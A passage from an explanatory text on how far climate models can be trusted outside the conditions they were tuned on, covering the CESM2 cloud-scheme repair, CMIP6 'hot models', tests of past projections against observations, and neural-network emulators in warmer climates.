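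The improvement was expected to cause part of this increase. Clouds with more liquid have less ice left to turn into liquid as the planet warms, so they brighten less. Nothing in the modern record showed whether the new value was too high.

*Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) tested the model, CESM2, on the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The simulation used a carbon dioxide level of 190 parts per million and included the ice sheets that covered much of North America and northern Europe. The simulated planet was more than 11 °C colder than before industrialisation. Proxies, which are natural records such as the chemistry of seabed sediments, indicate a cooling of about 5.6 °C, with a 95 per cent range of 4.4 to 6.8 °C. CESM2 also overestimated the warmth of warm periods 3 million and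 50 million years ago.

To find the cause, modellers replaced the new cloud schemes with the old ones, one at a time, without retuning. They ran each version for 100 years under both pre-industrial and ice-age conditions, and used a simplified ocean to find how each version responded to doubled carbon dioxide. All versions used a coarser grid than the original to save computing time.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age temperature change | Climate sensitivity |
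|---|---|---|
| Default | −9.0 °C | 6.1 °C |
| All cloud schemes from the previous model | −6.3 °C | 3.7 °C |
| Old turbulence and shallow-cloud scheme | −8.9 °C | 6.2 °C |
| Old cloud microphysics | −6.3 °C | 4.3 °C |
| Old rule for how ice crystals form | −5.9 °C | 3.8 °C |
| New schemes, with the cap on ice crystals removed | −6.9 °C | 5.0 °C |
| New schemes, with shorter time steps | −8.2 °C | 4.8 °C |
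| New schemes, with both repairs | −6.4 °C | 4.0 °C |

The default model is warmer here than in the 2021 simulation, partly because the 100-year run ended before the cooling finished. At the end, the simulated planet was still losing about 1 watt per square metre more than it received.

The swaps ruled out the turbulence scheme and suggested that the problem lay in the microphysics and the formation of ice. Returning to the old schemes would have corrected the ice-age simulation but lost the better physics and the improvement over the Southern Ocean, so the modellers looked for the fault within the new schemes.

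They found a line of code that capped the number of ice crystals. An earlier version needed the cap because its cruder formulas produced too many crystals. Developers later introduced a new rule for how crystals form but didn't update the cap to allow for the additional crystals. The new rule could therefore add ice to a cloud without adding crystals, so the existing crystals grew too large and fell out too quickly. This left the clouds with too little ice, which made the brightening that slows warming too weak.

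Removing the cap caused another problem. Over the northern mid-latitudes, the model now produced several hundred crystals per litre of cloud, roughly ten times what aircraft and other instruments have found. The count was too high because the microphysics updated the clouds only once every 10 minutes, too rarely to capture fast processes. With shorter steps the count fell, and below about 75 seconds it hardly changed, so the modellers cut the step to 75 seconds. This check tests the numerical method and requires no climate data.

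### Checking the repair

The modellers then made a final version with both repairs and some minor tuning. It reproduced the observed warming of about 1.1 °C between 1850 and 2014 about as well as the default did, but its sensitivity was 3.9 °C instead of 5.3 °C. The cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds had also weakened, from −1.7 to −1.3 watts per square metre, so both errors had shrunk together, as in the imaginary pair of models. Even when carbon dioxide was quadrupled, estimates of the two versions' sensitivity from the first 20 years differed by only 0.2 °C, and the gap opened later.

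The modellers also checked the repaired model separately against satellite data. It placed liquid clouds more accurately, with a correlation of 0.86 against the observed pattern, up from 0.76, and it removed much of the excess cloud in the Arctic. It was slightly worse at reproducing the effect of clouds on sunlight and heat, and its average rainfall was further from observations. The modellers judged it as good as the default for the present day.

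Three of the versions with older schemes had cooled about as much as the repaired one under ice-age conditions, and the modellers preferred the repaired version because its physics was more consistent. After they had used the ice age to choose between versions, it was no longer an independent test of the model. In a 500-year simulation, the repaired version was still heading for about 7.3 °C of cooling, slightly more than proxy evidence supports. The simulation left out the extra dust in ice-age air. It also held the seasonal cycle of vegetation fixed, because letting it respond added more than 1 °C of cooling and it was unclear whether that was realistic.

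A cold climate may also be an imperfect guide to a hot one. Versions in the table with stronger cloud feedback in the ice age also tended to have stronger cloud feedback under doubled carbon dioxide, with a correlation of 0.95. But they are all variants of a single model, and their feedback was on average somewhat stronger under warming. Feedbacks also depend on which regions warm or cool most, and ice sheets gave the ice age a distinctive pattern of cooling. Climate scientists have since found that the ice age constrains climate sensitivity more tightly when they account for this pattern.

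The default CESM2 failed as a correlative model does. Its errors cancelled within the range of the historical record but not outside it, just as the two curves for the imaginary tree agreed up to 18 °C and diverged at 22 °C. An ecologist whose regression fails against fossil pollen can refit the coefficients, but the regression has no step representing frost or drought to inspect for a mistake. The CESM2 team could trace the failure to particular lines of code, show on physical grounds that they were wrong, and compare the corrected clouds with satellite data unrelated to the ice age.

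### Too many hot models

Other models had the same problem as CESM2. Modelling centres run their models through common experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Its sixth round, CMIP6, supplied the simulations for the IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest article by climate scientists, reports that 18 per cent of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and that 27 per cent were more sensitive than any model in the previous round.

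Earlier IPCC reports had mostly averaged the models and treated the spread between them as the uncertainty. That worked reasonably well while the models' range resembled the range from other evidence. In CMIP6 the models spread further apart while other evidence was narrowing the range. A 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues combined historical observations, past climates and studies of individual processes, and put the likely sensitivity between 2.6 and 4.1 °C.

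The IPCC therefore stopped treating all models as equally plausible. *Too Hot To Be True*, a talk for climate-impact researchers (Lange, 2022), lists the evidence the IPCC used: past climates, observed surface temperatures, ocean heat content, and models of physical processes. The IPCC assessed the likely range of climate sensitivity as 2.5 to 4 °C. To project global temperature, it averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched past warming. It then combined that average with the results of an emulator, a fast model built to reproduce the global behaviour of slower ones, whose sensitivity had been set from the combined evidence. Depending on the emissions scenario, the projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C below the plain average of the CMIP6 models.

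Combining different kinds of evidence makes a badly wrong estimate of climate sensitivity less likely, because each kind has different weaknesses. Uncertainty about aerosol cooling makes the historical record harder to interpret, but it matters much less for the ice age, where the main uncertainties are the ice sheets and the proxies. Studies of individual clouds avoid both problems but may miss changes that take decades to develop.

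The IPCC's adjusted projections covered little beyond global temperature and sea level, so researchers who needed local rainfall or daily heat extremes still had to use the original models. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in Nature, urged them to follow the IPCC's lead. The guest article on Carbon Brief describes two ways of doing so. One is to discard models whose transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year, is outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This removes about 40 per cent of the models and nearly reproduces the IPCC's global projections. The other is to keep every model but compare them all at the same amount of warming, such as 2 °C, whenever each one reaches it. Over-sensitive models can then still inform questions such as future drought in the North American southwest, where the models disagree for reasons largely unrelated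 to their sensitivity.

Neither method rules out the hot models. The guest article puts the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C at more than 5 per cent and recommends using the hot models to study that risk.

A finer grid would remove the need for some parameterisations. Researchers have run a global atmosphere and ocean model with grid squares small enough to simulate storm clouds directly, without a formula for convection. When they quadrupled carbon dioxide, the response over four months was broadly similar to a conventional model's, but with stronger contrasts between regions. Four months is far too short to measure climate sensitivity, and they still had to tune the model's energy balance to keep its temperature from drifting.

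## How climate projections have fared

Climate modellers have published projections of global warming since 1970, and many are now old enough to compare with what happened. The IPCC gave three reasons for trusting the models in *How Reliable Are the Models Used to Make Projections of Future Climate Change?* (2007). The models rest on established physical laws, such as the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. They reproduce many features of the present climate, including the patterns of temperature and the advance and retreat of the monsoons. They also reproduce past changes, such as the cooling of the oceans in the last ice age and the warming of the past century. The IPCC had more confidence in the models' estimates of temperature than of rainfall, and more in estimates for whole continents than for smaller regions. It listed clouds, tropical rainfall and El Niño (an irregular warming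 of the tropical Pacific) as continuing problems.

Modellers tune climate models to match the present climate, so a good match is weaker evidence of a model's accuracy than it looks. CESM2 matched the warming of the twentieth century but failed to reproduce the ice age climate. Forecasts are a stricter test because modellers can't tune a model to fit a climate that hasn't happened yet.

### The cooling after Mount Pinatubo

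Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze of sulphuric acid droplets that reflect sunlight. James Hansen, a climatologist at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and his colleagues used a climate model to forecast the effect. A year after the eruption, before the outcome was known, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* reported that Hansen called it "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate.

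The team chose the model it had used for its 1988 greenhouse projections, so a failed prediction would have cast doubt on those projections too. The model was crude, with grid squares of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude (about 900 by 1,100 kilometres at the equator), and it couldn't simulate changes in ocean currents. From measurements available in September 1991, the team estimated that the haze would block about 1.7 times as much energy as the haze from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982.

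Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, forecast that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992. They expected the cooling to outweigh the warming from a developing El Niño by mid-1992, and record warmth to return later in the decade. Global temperature fell by about half a degree and was lowest in September to November 1992. A news item in Science, *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, reported the year-end figures as a success for the forecast. Global temperature set new records in the second half of the 1990s.

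Hansen, Sato and colleagues (1996) described the forecast's errors in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*. The model cooled somewhat more than the real world. In the first three months of both 1992 and 1993, the globe was about 0.4 °C warmer than the model, with the extra warmth over Asia and North America. The model's stratosphere, which warms because the droplets absorb heat, also returned to normal too soon. This second error came from the information given to the model rather than from its equations. The team had assumed that the droplets would shrink within six months, as they did after El Chichón, but Pinatubo's droplets grew for about a year.

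Hansen, Sato and colleagues compared modeled cooling with the average observed after the five largest eruptions since 1880. Observed global cooling peaked at about 0.25 °C, while models typically gave about 0.5 °C. The researchers considered several explanations, including errors in estimates of how much sunlight the older eruptions blocked and in how models treat the ocean. They thought it unlikely that the models' climate sensitivity was too high, partly because brief cooling depends only weakly on it.

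A simple calculation shows why. For a surface layer that takes *C* watts per square metre, sustained for a year, to change by 1 degree, the temperature change after *t* years of a steady forcing is

Δ*T* = (*F*/*λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−*λt*/*C*))

Suppose an eruption removes 3 watts per square metre for one year and *C* is 5, which corresponds to roughly the top 50 metres of the sea. With the feedback parameters of the two imaginary models described earlier, 1.25 and 0.70, the planet cools by 0.53 and 0.56 degrees. If the forcing lasted for ever, the cooling would reach 2.4 and 4.3 degrees. A year is too short for the difference in *λ* to affect the peak much, so a correct forecast of the peak is weak evidence about the eventual warming from carbon dioxide. The recovery is more informative, because after another three and a half years the remaining cooling is 0.22 degrees in the first model and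 0.34 in the second.

### Using the eruption to test water vapour

A warmer atmosphere should hold more water vapour and a cooler one less, and the cooling after the Pinatubo eruption let climatologists check this. The water vapour feedback produces about half of the warming in climate models, and in the 1990s some researchers doubted its strength and even its sign.

Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002), in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, simulated the five years from January 1991 with a climate model, three times with the observed haze and three times without it. Satellites had measured a fall of about 3 per cent in the atmosphere's water vapour when the cooling of the lower atmosphere peaked at about half a degree, and the model dried by the same amount. That is about 6 per cent per degree, the rate that the Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives for the lower atmosphere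 if relative humidity stays constant.

Most of this vapour is near the ground, but vapour 5 to 10 kilometres up has a disproportionate effect on the heat that escapes to space. Measurements at those heights are less reliable, so the team compared the model with raw satellite readings of infrared radiation at 6.7 microns, which comes mostly from water vapour there. If the air had cooled without drying, the radiation would have come from the same height and looked about 0.8 degrees colder. When the air also dries, the radiation comes from lower, warmer air and the reading hardly changes. The satellites recorded less than half of the 0.8-degree drop, in agreement with the model.

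The team then reran the model without the effect of changing water vapour on outgoing heat. The table gives the average cooling of the lower atmosphere from June 1991 to December 1995.

| | Average cooling |
|---|---|
| Satellite observations | 0.30 °C |
| Model with water vapour feedback | 0.31 °C |
| Model without it | 0.19 °C |

Removing the influence of El Niño from the observations raises the observed figure to 0.33 °C. Soden and colleagues acknowledge that another process, such as clouds, could supply the missing amplification, but the observed drying makes water vapour the obvious candidate. The model held clouds fixed, so the experiment does not test how clouds respond. A volcanic eruption also differs from a greenhouse gas because it cools the planet briefly by blocking sunlight. Del Genio (2002) nevertheless concluded in *The dust settles on water vapor feedback* that greenhouse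 warming should also produce a substantial feedback.

Douglass and Knox read the eruption differently, estimating that the planet warms by only 0.18 degrees for each watt per square metre and responds within about six months. At 4 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide, that is 0.7 degrees, the same as for a black planet with no atmosphere. Robock, who had worked with Soden on the 2002 study, replied that it had observed each link in the feedback, and that Wigley and colleagues had reached the same result by a very different method. Temperature alone cannot easily settle the disagreement. The surface may recover quickly because the planet sheds less heat to space while it is cold, or because warmth comes up from deeper water, and only the first bears on climate sensitivity. The measurements of water vapour are better evidence because they follow the feedback itself.

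Modellers still use eruptions to test their models. The Hunga Tonga volcano put a large amount of water vapour into the stratosphere in 2022, and several groups ran their models on the event. According to CMIP's (2026) account of its conference that year, Margot Clyne examined two aerosol models that gave different results for the eruption and traced part of the difference to an algorithm in one of them that made particles fall too fast.

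### Projections since 1970

While the Pinatubo eruption tested the response to a short shock, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested forecasts of slow warming in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

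A projection can go wrong because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because its makers guessed wrongly how much people would emit. To separate these errors, the team calculated the warming per unit of forcing and scaled it to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*

Suppose a model projected 0.6 degrees of warming from 1.2 watts per square metre of added forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.4 degrees while the forcing rose by 0.8. The projection was 50 per cent too warm, but both cases imply the same 1.85 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The model's physics was right, so the error came from its assumption about emissions.

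Of the 17 projections, 10 agreed with observed temperatures within the uncertainties, four projected too much warming and three too little. When warming was compared per unit of forcing, 14 agreed. The best-known case is the middle scenario that Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. It overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Its carbon dioxide was nearly right, but it had too much methane and too many halocarbons, such as CFC-12, and its total forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21 per cent too high (1.54 divided by 1.27). Part of that excess comes from comparing the model's air temperatures with records that use water temperatures over the sea, which makes models look about 7 per cent too warm. The rest is within the uncertainties.

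Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and a forecast of no change scores 0.

| Projection | Score on temperature | Score on implied response |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
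| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average is the same in both columns because correcting for emissions improves some scores and lowers others. Manabe and Mitchell assumed that the planet reaches its full warming at once, without the delay from the oceans, so their models responded too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too small, and the errors roughly cancelled. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, points to Mitchell as the clearest case of a good forecast from offsetting errors. He also calls Sawyer's accuracy somewhat fortuitous. Rasool and Schneider projected weak warming because they left out the adjustment of the stratosphere and the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. When Schneider and Thompson redid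 the calculation in 1981, the result was far more accurate.

"Agreed with observations" is a fairly lenient standard, since the score for the implied response in Manabe's projection could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94. Three of the 17 projections also came from one model run with different emissions. But the early forecasters had little warming to extrapolate. Around 1970, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, and a trend line through recent temperatures would probably have predicted further cooling. The forecasters relied on the physics of carbon dioxide to predict warming, and the world then warmed.

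The change in conditions was modest. Carbon dioxide rose from about 325 parts per million in 1970 to about 405 in 2017, which adds 4 × log₂(405/325), or 1.3 watts per square metre, while quadrupling the pre-industrial level adds 8. Models with very different sensitivities can give similar warming over such a small range, as the two imaginary models did, so warming at much higher concentrations remains uncertain despite half a century of good forecasts.

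### Beyond global temperature

*Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce observed trends in 27 features of the climate. It counts ten successes, in which most models get both the direction and the size of the trend right, and seven partial successes, in which the direction is right but the size is wrong or in doubt. Models and observations disagree in six cases, and the evidence is too uncertain to judge in the other four. The table gives examples.

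| Trend | Verdict | How models compare with observations |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | Success | Most match the long-term rise |
| Total water vapour in the air | Success | They match the global rise |
| Arctic warming | Success | The observed warming is within the simulated range |
| Arctic warming relative to the world | Partial success | They may underestimate the difference |
| Growth of the Earth's energy imbalance since 2001 | Partial success | They show too little growth |
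| Rainfall contrast between wet and dry tropics | Partial success | Most show too small an increase |
| Temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific | Failure | Most show it weakening, but it strengthened |
| Winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951 | Failure | They miss its strengthening |
| Humidity near the ground in arid regions | Failure | They show a rise that has not happened |
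| Winter cooling in central Eurasia | Uncertain | It is at the edge of the simulated range |

The most prominent failure of climate projections is in the tropical Pacific. In most simulations, greenhouse gases warm the eastern side more than the western side. Since 1979 the east has warmed less than the west, and part of it has cooled. Because the Pacific also varies a lot by chance, Simpson and colleagues compared the observations with 495 simulations, many of them repeated runs of the same model from slightly different starting points. Only one simulation produced a trend as large as the best estimate of the observed trend, and only 20 produced one as large as the lowest estimate.

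This failure makes the models' success in projecting global temperature less convincing. Models that simulate too much warming in the eastern Pacific also tend to simulate more global warming. Yet observed global warming is greater than the models would predict given how little the eastern Pacific has warmed. Part of the agreement on global temperature may therefore come from errors that offset each other.

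Climate models have wrongly predicted humidity in arid regions, even though the physical law behind the prediction is sound. The models increase moisture near the ground at close to the Clausius–Clapeyron rate, but observed moisture has not risen on average. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation sets only the maximum amount of moisture, and desert air needs a source of water to get closer to it. The assumption that actual moisture rises at the same rate as the maximum seems to fail in these regions, though it works for the globe as a whole, which is mostly ocean.

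Earth's energy imbalance, *N* in the equation *N* = *F* − *λ*Δ*T*, has grown faster than models simulate. If the models have the warming Δ*T* right, either the forcing *F* has risen more than the modellers assumed or *λ* is smaller than in the models, which would mean a higher climate sensitivity. Simpson and colleagues think the mismatch may be related to the Pacific pattern. Part of the recent growth is less troubling because, according to CMIP's conference account, models can reproduce jumps like the one in 2023, when a long cool phase in the Pacific gave way to El Niño.

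Some mismatches have come from errors in the observations. An apparent increase in severe winter cold in the northern hemisphere disappeared once researchers allowed for changes in where and when weather stations had taken readings. Early satellite records showed too little warming in the lower atmosphere, and better processing brought them closer to the models. The disagreement over how fast the tropics are expanding also shrank as the data improved. Simpson and colleagues add that a mismatch is probably easier to publish than a match, and that anyone who checks enough regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

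The Pacific mismatch is still the dominant problem in CMIP's account, although simulations with a much finer grid come closer to the observed changes in sea temperature and sea level. One proposed reason for the improvement is that many coarser models produce a second band of tropical rain south of the equator, where the real eastern Pacific has none, and this band may stop cooling in the south from reaching the equator. Only a few models have run at such fine resolution, so the improvement may not hold in other models.

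### Sea ice and the wrong reasons

A model can reproduce a past trend for the wrong reasons. The average simulation from the generation of models before CMIP6 reproduced the decline of Arctic sea ice, but Rosenblum and Eisenman found that only simulations that warmed the globe too much matched the size of the observed decline. Suppose the Arctic loses 3 million square kilometres of ice for each degree of global warming, and the world has warmed by 1 degree. A model that loses only 2 million per degree but warms by 1.5 degrees gets the right loss of 3 million, but for a future with 2 degrees of warming it will give 4 million instead of 6. A similar doubt applies to extreme rainfall. At the 2026 conference, Chad Thackeray showed that models agree with the observed increase in extreme rainfall when they simulate their own oceans, but tend to underestimate it when modellers supply the observed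 sea temperatures.

Antarctic sea ice grew slowly from 1979 to 2014, by 0.2 to 0.3 million square kilometres per decade, and has since shrunk by about 1.6 or 1.7 million per decade. Holmes and colleagues fitted one straight line to the whole period up to 2023 and concluded that the recent losses had brought the observations back into agreement with the models. Roach and Polvani (2026), in *Persistent Antarctic Sea Ice Biases in CMIP6 Models*, object that a straight line cannot describe a slow rise followed by a steep fall. They examined the two periods separately and found that only 8 of 462 simulations matched the growth, only 12 of 218 matched the decline, and none resembled the observations in both periods.

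The eight simulations that matched the growth typically had half the observed area of ice or less, and put the gains and losses in the wrong places. The simulations with the most realistic area showed strong declines when the real ice was growing. Roach and Polvani also note that models of the ocean and ice alone, driven by observed weather, do capture the changes, as do climate models whose winds are pushed towards the observed ones. This suggests that the error is in the simulated atmosphere or in how it interacts with the ocean and ice. As in the spring and damper example, a part that works with the right inputs can still go wrong in the full system.

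### What a good match proves

Scientists and philosophers disagree about how far such comparisons justify trust in projections for the end of the century. In *Building confidence in climate model projections*, Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) distinguish empirical accuracy, meaning that a model's results match observations, from robustness, meaning that different models agree on a result. Neither shows that a model is adequate for projecting a different climate. Mitchell's forecast was accurate despite two errors, and the models' robust result that the eastern Pacific should have warmed faster contradicts the record so far. Baumberger and colleagues also consider how well background knowledge, such as established physical theory, supports the model. They regard the three together as reasons that strengthen one another, not as proof.

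Hargreaves and Annan (2014) apply a similar standard in *Can we trust climate models?* They find it credible that the world will warm by around 2 to 4 °C over this century, depending on emissions, that land will warm about 50 per cent more than the oceans, that high latitudes will warm more than the tropics, and that the water cycle will generally intensify. Physical reasoning supports these predictions independently of the full models, and simulations of the ice age reproduce the large-scale temperature patterns. At smaller scales, Hargreaves and Annan found little evidence that predictions can be trusted. For many regions, models disagreed even on whether rainfall would rise or fall. An analysis they cite found that climate models did clearly worse than simple empirical methods at forecasting a few years to a decade ahead.

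Hargreaves and Annan asked whether anyone could prove the broad climate predictions wrong without waiting a hundred years. One way would be to build a rival model on different principles that reproduces today's climate equally well but projects little warming. Nobody has done so, although a scientist who succeeded would become famous. Hargreaves and Annan take this as evidence that no such model works. They concede that social pressure or convenience might also explain it, since modelling groups share ideas and even code, and they know of no good way to decide between the two explanations.

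Stainforth and colleagues (2007) are more sceptical. They accept that models help to show that climate change is a serious problem, but they object to using complex models to predict many variables at many scales, decades ahead. Such projections extrapolate to a state that nobody has observed, so observations cannot calibrate the model for it. Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts within ten years to learn how often they are right, but there has not been time since 1970 for two consecutive thirty-year climate forecasts. Knutti and colleagues (2017) draw the same contrast with weather forecasting.

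The dispute affects how scientists combine models. The IPCC's 2021 projections used studies that gave more weight to models that matched past warming. To test such weights, researchers often treat one model's output as if it were the real world, weight the other models by how well they match that model's past, and check whether the weighted projection predicts its future. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) reports that some weighting methods do well on this test. It also sets out Stainforth and colleagues' objection that success in predicting another model gives only limited confidence about the real climate, because all models differ from it in fundamental ways and share some limitations.

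Their objection is strongest where a projection depends on numbers constrained only by the present climate, such as the humidity at which clouds form. It is much weaker for the forcing from carbon dioxide, which laboratories have tested under the conditions of a future atmosphere. Past forecasts support this distinction. Projections of global temperature since 1970 depended mainly on the forcing and a rough value of *λ*, and they were useful even when the models had no winds or currents.

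The evidence best supports projections of global temperature over the next few decades for a given path of emissions. It also supports faster warming over land and in the Arctic, and a moister atmosphere overall, because each has a physical explanation and has already been observed. Confidence is weaker in how much the planet will eventually warm at two or four times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide concentration. That warming depends on clouds, and the ice age and other past climates constrain it more than any forecast checked so far. Confidence is weakest for regional winds, rainfall and the pattern of ocean warming. For example, summers in western and central Europe have warmed and dried more than most climate models simulate, so a beech or oak model that uses those simulations may underestimate the heat and drought the trees will face.

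## Learned climate models in warmer climates than they were trained on

A full climate model takes so much computing time that modellers can simulate only a limited number of possible futures. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to do some or all of the work. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers in small steps until the output matches a set of examples. Unless somebody builds physics into it, the network is a very flexible correlative model. Climate scientists call it an emulator, whether it imitates a slower model or a historical record.

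Researchers can test a climate emulator in an unfamiliar climate more cleanly than a species model. Ecologists can check species models only against patchy fossils and simulated past climates. An emulator is a neural network trained to imitate a climate model, so researchers can run the original model in a warmer world and compare the two at every place and hour. In a common version of this test, they raise the sea surface temperature by 4 °C everywhere and compare the simulated atmospheres. The original model may itself be wrong about the real world, so an emulator can pass the test while reproducing that model's errors, including any in its clouds.

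### Three designs

One kind of emulator predicts temperature or rainfall from emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot over time, without simulating the weather.

ACE2 (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a neural network with 450 million parameters that simulates the weather. It takes in the state of the atmosphere, in eight layers on a 1-degree grid, and predicts the state six hours later, which becomes its next input. A simulated year takes 1,460 of these steps, and the network can simulate about 1,500 years in a day. Researchers supply the sea temperature and carbon dioxide concentration, and a built-in correction keeps the total amounts of dry air and water in balance.

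NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves the equations for the large-scale flow of the atmosphere, as a conventional climate model does, but uses a neural network in place of the parameterisations of clouds, radiation and turbulence. It was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model.

### The first test at 4 °C

Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, ran an early test of a learned cloud scheme on a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. The original climate model was slow because each grid square contained a small, detailed cloud model. They trained a network with about half a million parameters on one simulated year (140 million examples) to predict how clouds and radiation heat and moisten the air, then ran the planet for five years with the network in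 place of the cloud model. The average climate and the heaviest rainfall closely matched the original, and the simulation ran ten times faster.

Rasp and colleagues' neural network, trained on the original climate, failed when they warmed the sea by 4 °C. It blurred the heating in the main tropical rain belt and produced large temperature errors, especially in the stratosphere. A second network, trained only on the warmer climate, worked near the equator when they returned it to the original climate but failed at the poles, where the air was colder than any in its training data. A third network, trained on half a year from each climate, worked well in both and at unseen temperatures in between. They concluded that their network could interpolate between extremes but could not extrapolate much beyond them.

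A species model also has to extrapolate past the warmest site in its data, but it is harder to predict how a neural network will extrapolate. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) found in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* that networks trained in different ways on the same data could give drastically different predictions outside it.

### Choosing inputs that stay in range

Three inputs to the learned cloud scheme changed markedly with warming, so Beucler and colleagues tried to repair the scheme by replacing each with a related quantity that changed much less. They trained networks on a planet whose sea was 4 °C colder than the reference and tested them on one whose sea was 4 °C warmer.

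The first input was specific humidity, the grams of water vapour in a kilogram of air. At sea level, air at 27 °C can hold at most about 22 grams, while air at 31 °C and 85 per cent relative humidity holds about 24. If the training climate never exceeded 27 °C, ordinary air in the warmer climate is outside the range the network was trained on. The team instead used relative humidity, which measures how close air is to saturation, because it stays mostly between 0 and 100 per cent in any climate.

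The team replaced the second input, the temperature at each height, with the buoyancy a rising plume of air would have there. Storm clouds form when air rising from near the ground is warmer, and so lighter, than the air around it. A warmer climate raises both temperatures but changes the difference between them much less.

The third input was the latent heat flux, the heat that leaves the surface through evaporation. It is roughly

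*LHF* ≈ *L* × *ρ* × *c* × *U* × Δ*q*

where *L* is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, *ρ* the density of the air, *c* a roughly constant coefficient, *U* the wind speed and Δ*q* how far the air near the surface is from saturation. The last term grows with warming, and dividing by it leaves a quantity that depends mainly on the wind.

In the warm tropics, a network with the original inputs had about ten times the error it had in the cold climate. Replacing specific humidity alone cut that error by a factor of 5 to 10, and the other two replacements mostly reduced it further. The table gives mean squared errors for the whole planet, in W²/m⁴.

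| Model | Training climate | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | Cold | 287 | 759 |
| Linear regression, new inputs | Cold | 294 | 671 |
| Network, original inputs | Cold | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, new inputs | Cold | 168 | 422 |
| Network, original inputs | Warm | 386 | 363 |

With the original inputs, the network's flexibility helped it easily beat the regression in its training climate but hurt it in the warm one, where it did almost three times as badly. With the new inputs, its error in the warm climate was only 16 per cent higher than that of a network trained there.

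The new inputs work because they contain established theory. For example, a network that receives relative humidity doesn't have to learn the Clausius–Clapeyron relation from a narrow range of temperatures. This turns much of the extrapolation into interpolation. The new inputs also made some misleading correlations less harmful. Temperatures at different heights tend to rise and fall together, and probably partly for this reason, the original network's estimate of heating at one height depended on conditions at many others. With the new inputs, it depended mostly on conditions at the same height.

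Changing the inputs has limits. The team tested single predictions and did not run the networks inside a climate model, where small errors can build up. Evaporation over land doesn't follow the formula well, because soil can run dry. When the team moved networks from the ocean planet to one with continents, at the same cold setting, the new inputs cut the error from 1,098 to 297, but a plain regression did better, with an error of 242. The method also requires knowing which quantities will stay within the training range.

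### When sea temperature and carbon dioxide come apart

Changing a network's inputs cannot help it separate the effects of two causes that always change together in its data. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together over the past 80 years, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues acknowledged that ACE2's responses to changing them separately were "not entirely realistic". Similarly, a species model cannot separate the effects of July and January temperatures when the two are perfectly correlated across its sites.

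In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) found large errors in versions of ACE2 trained on simulations by SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model. They ran a version trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020 with the sea warming as observed but carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level. The air near the surface warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, well short of SHiELD's result, because the network gave carbon dioxide too much weight. With the sea 4 °C warmer and carbon dioxide unchanged, it simulated colder land.

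A second version was trained on climates that had already adjusted to one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide concentration. When the team abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere jumped almost at once to the state it should have approached gradually as the sea warmed. Rainfall dropped by nearly 1 millimetre a day, about ten times as much as in SHiELD.

Nine new SHiELD simulations varied sea temperature and carbon dioxide independently. The sea warmed by 1 °C a year for five years, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. The central values were one, two and four times the recent concentration, so the highest possible level was 16 times the recent concentration. These conditions are unrealistic, but they break the correlation between sea temperature and carbon dioxide, as growth-chamber experiments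 do for plants.

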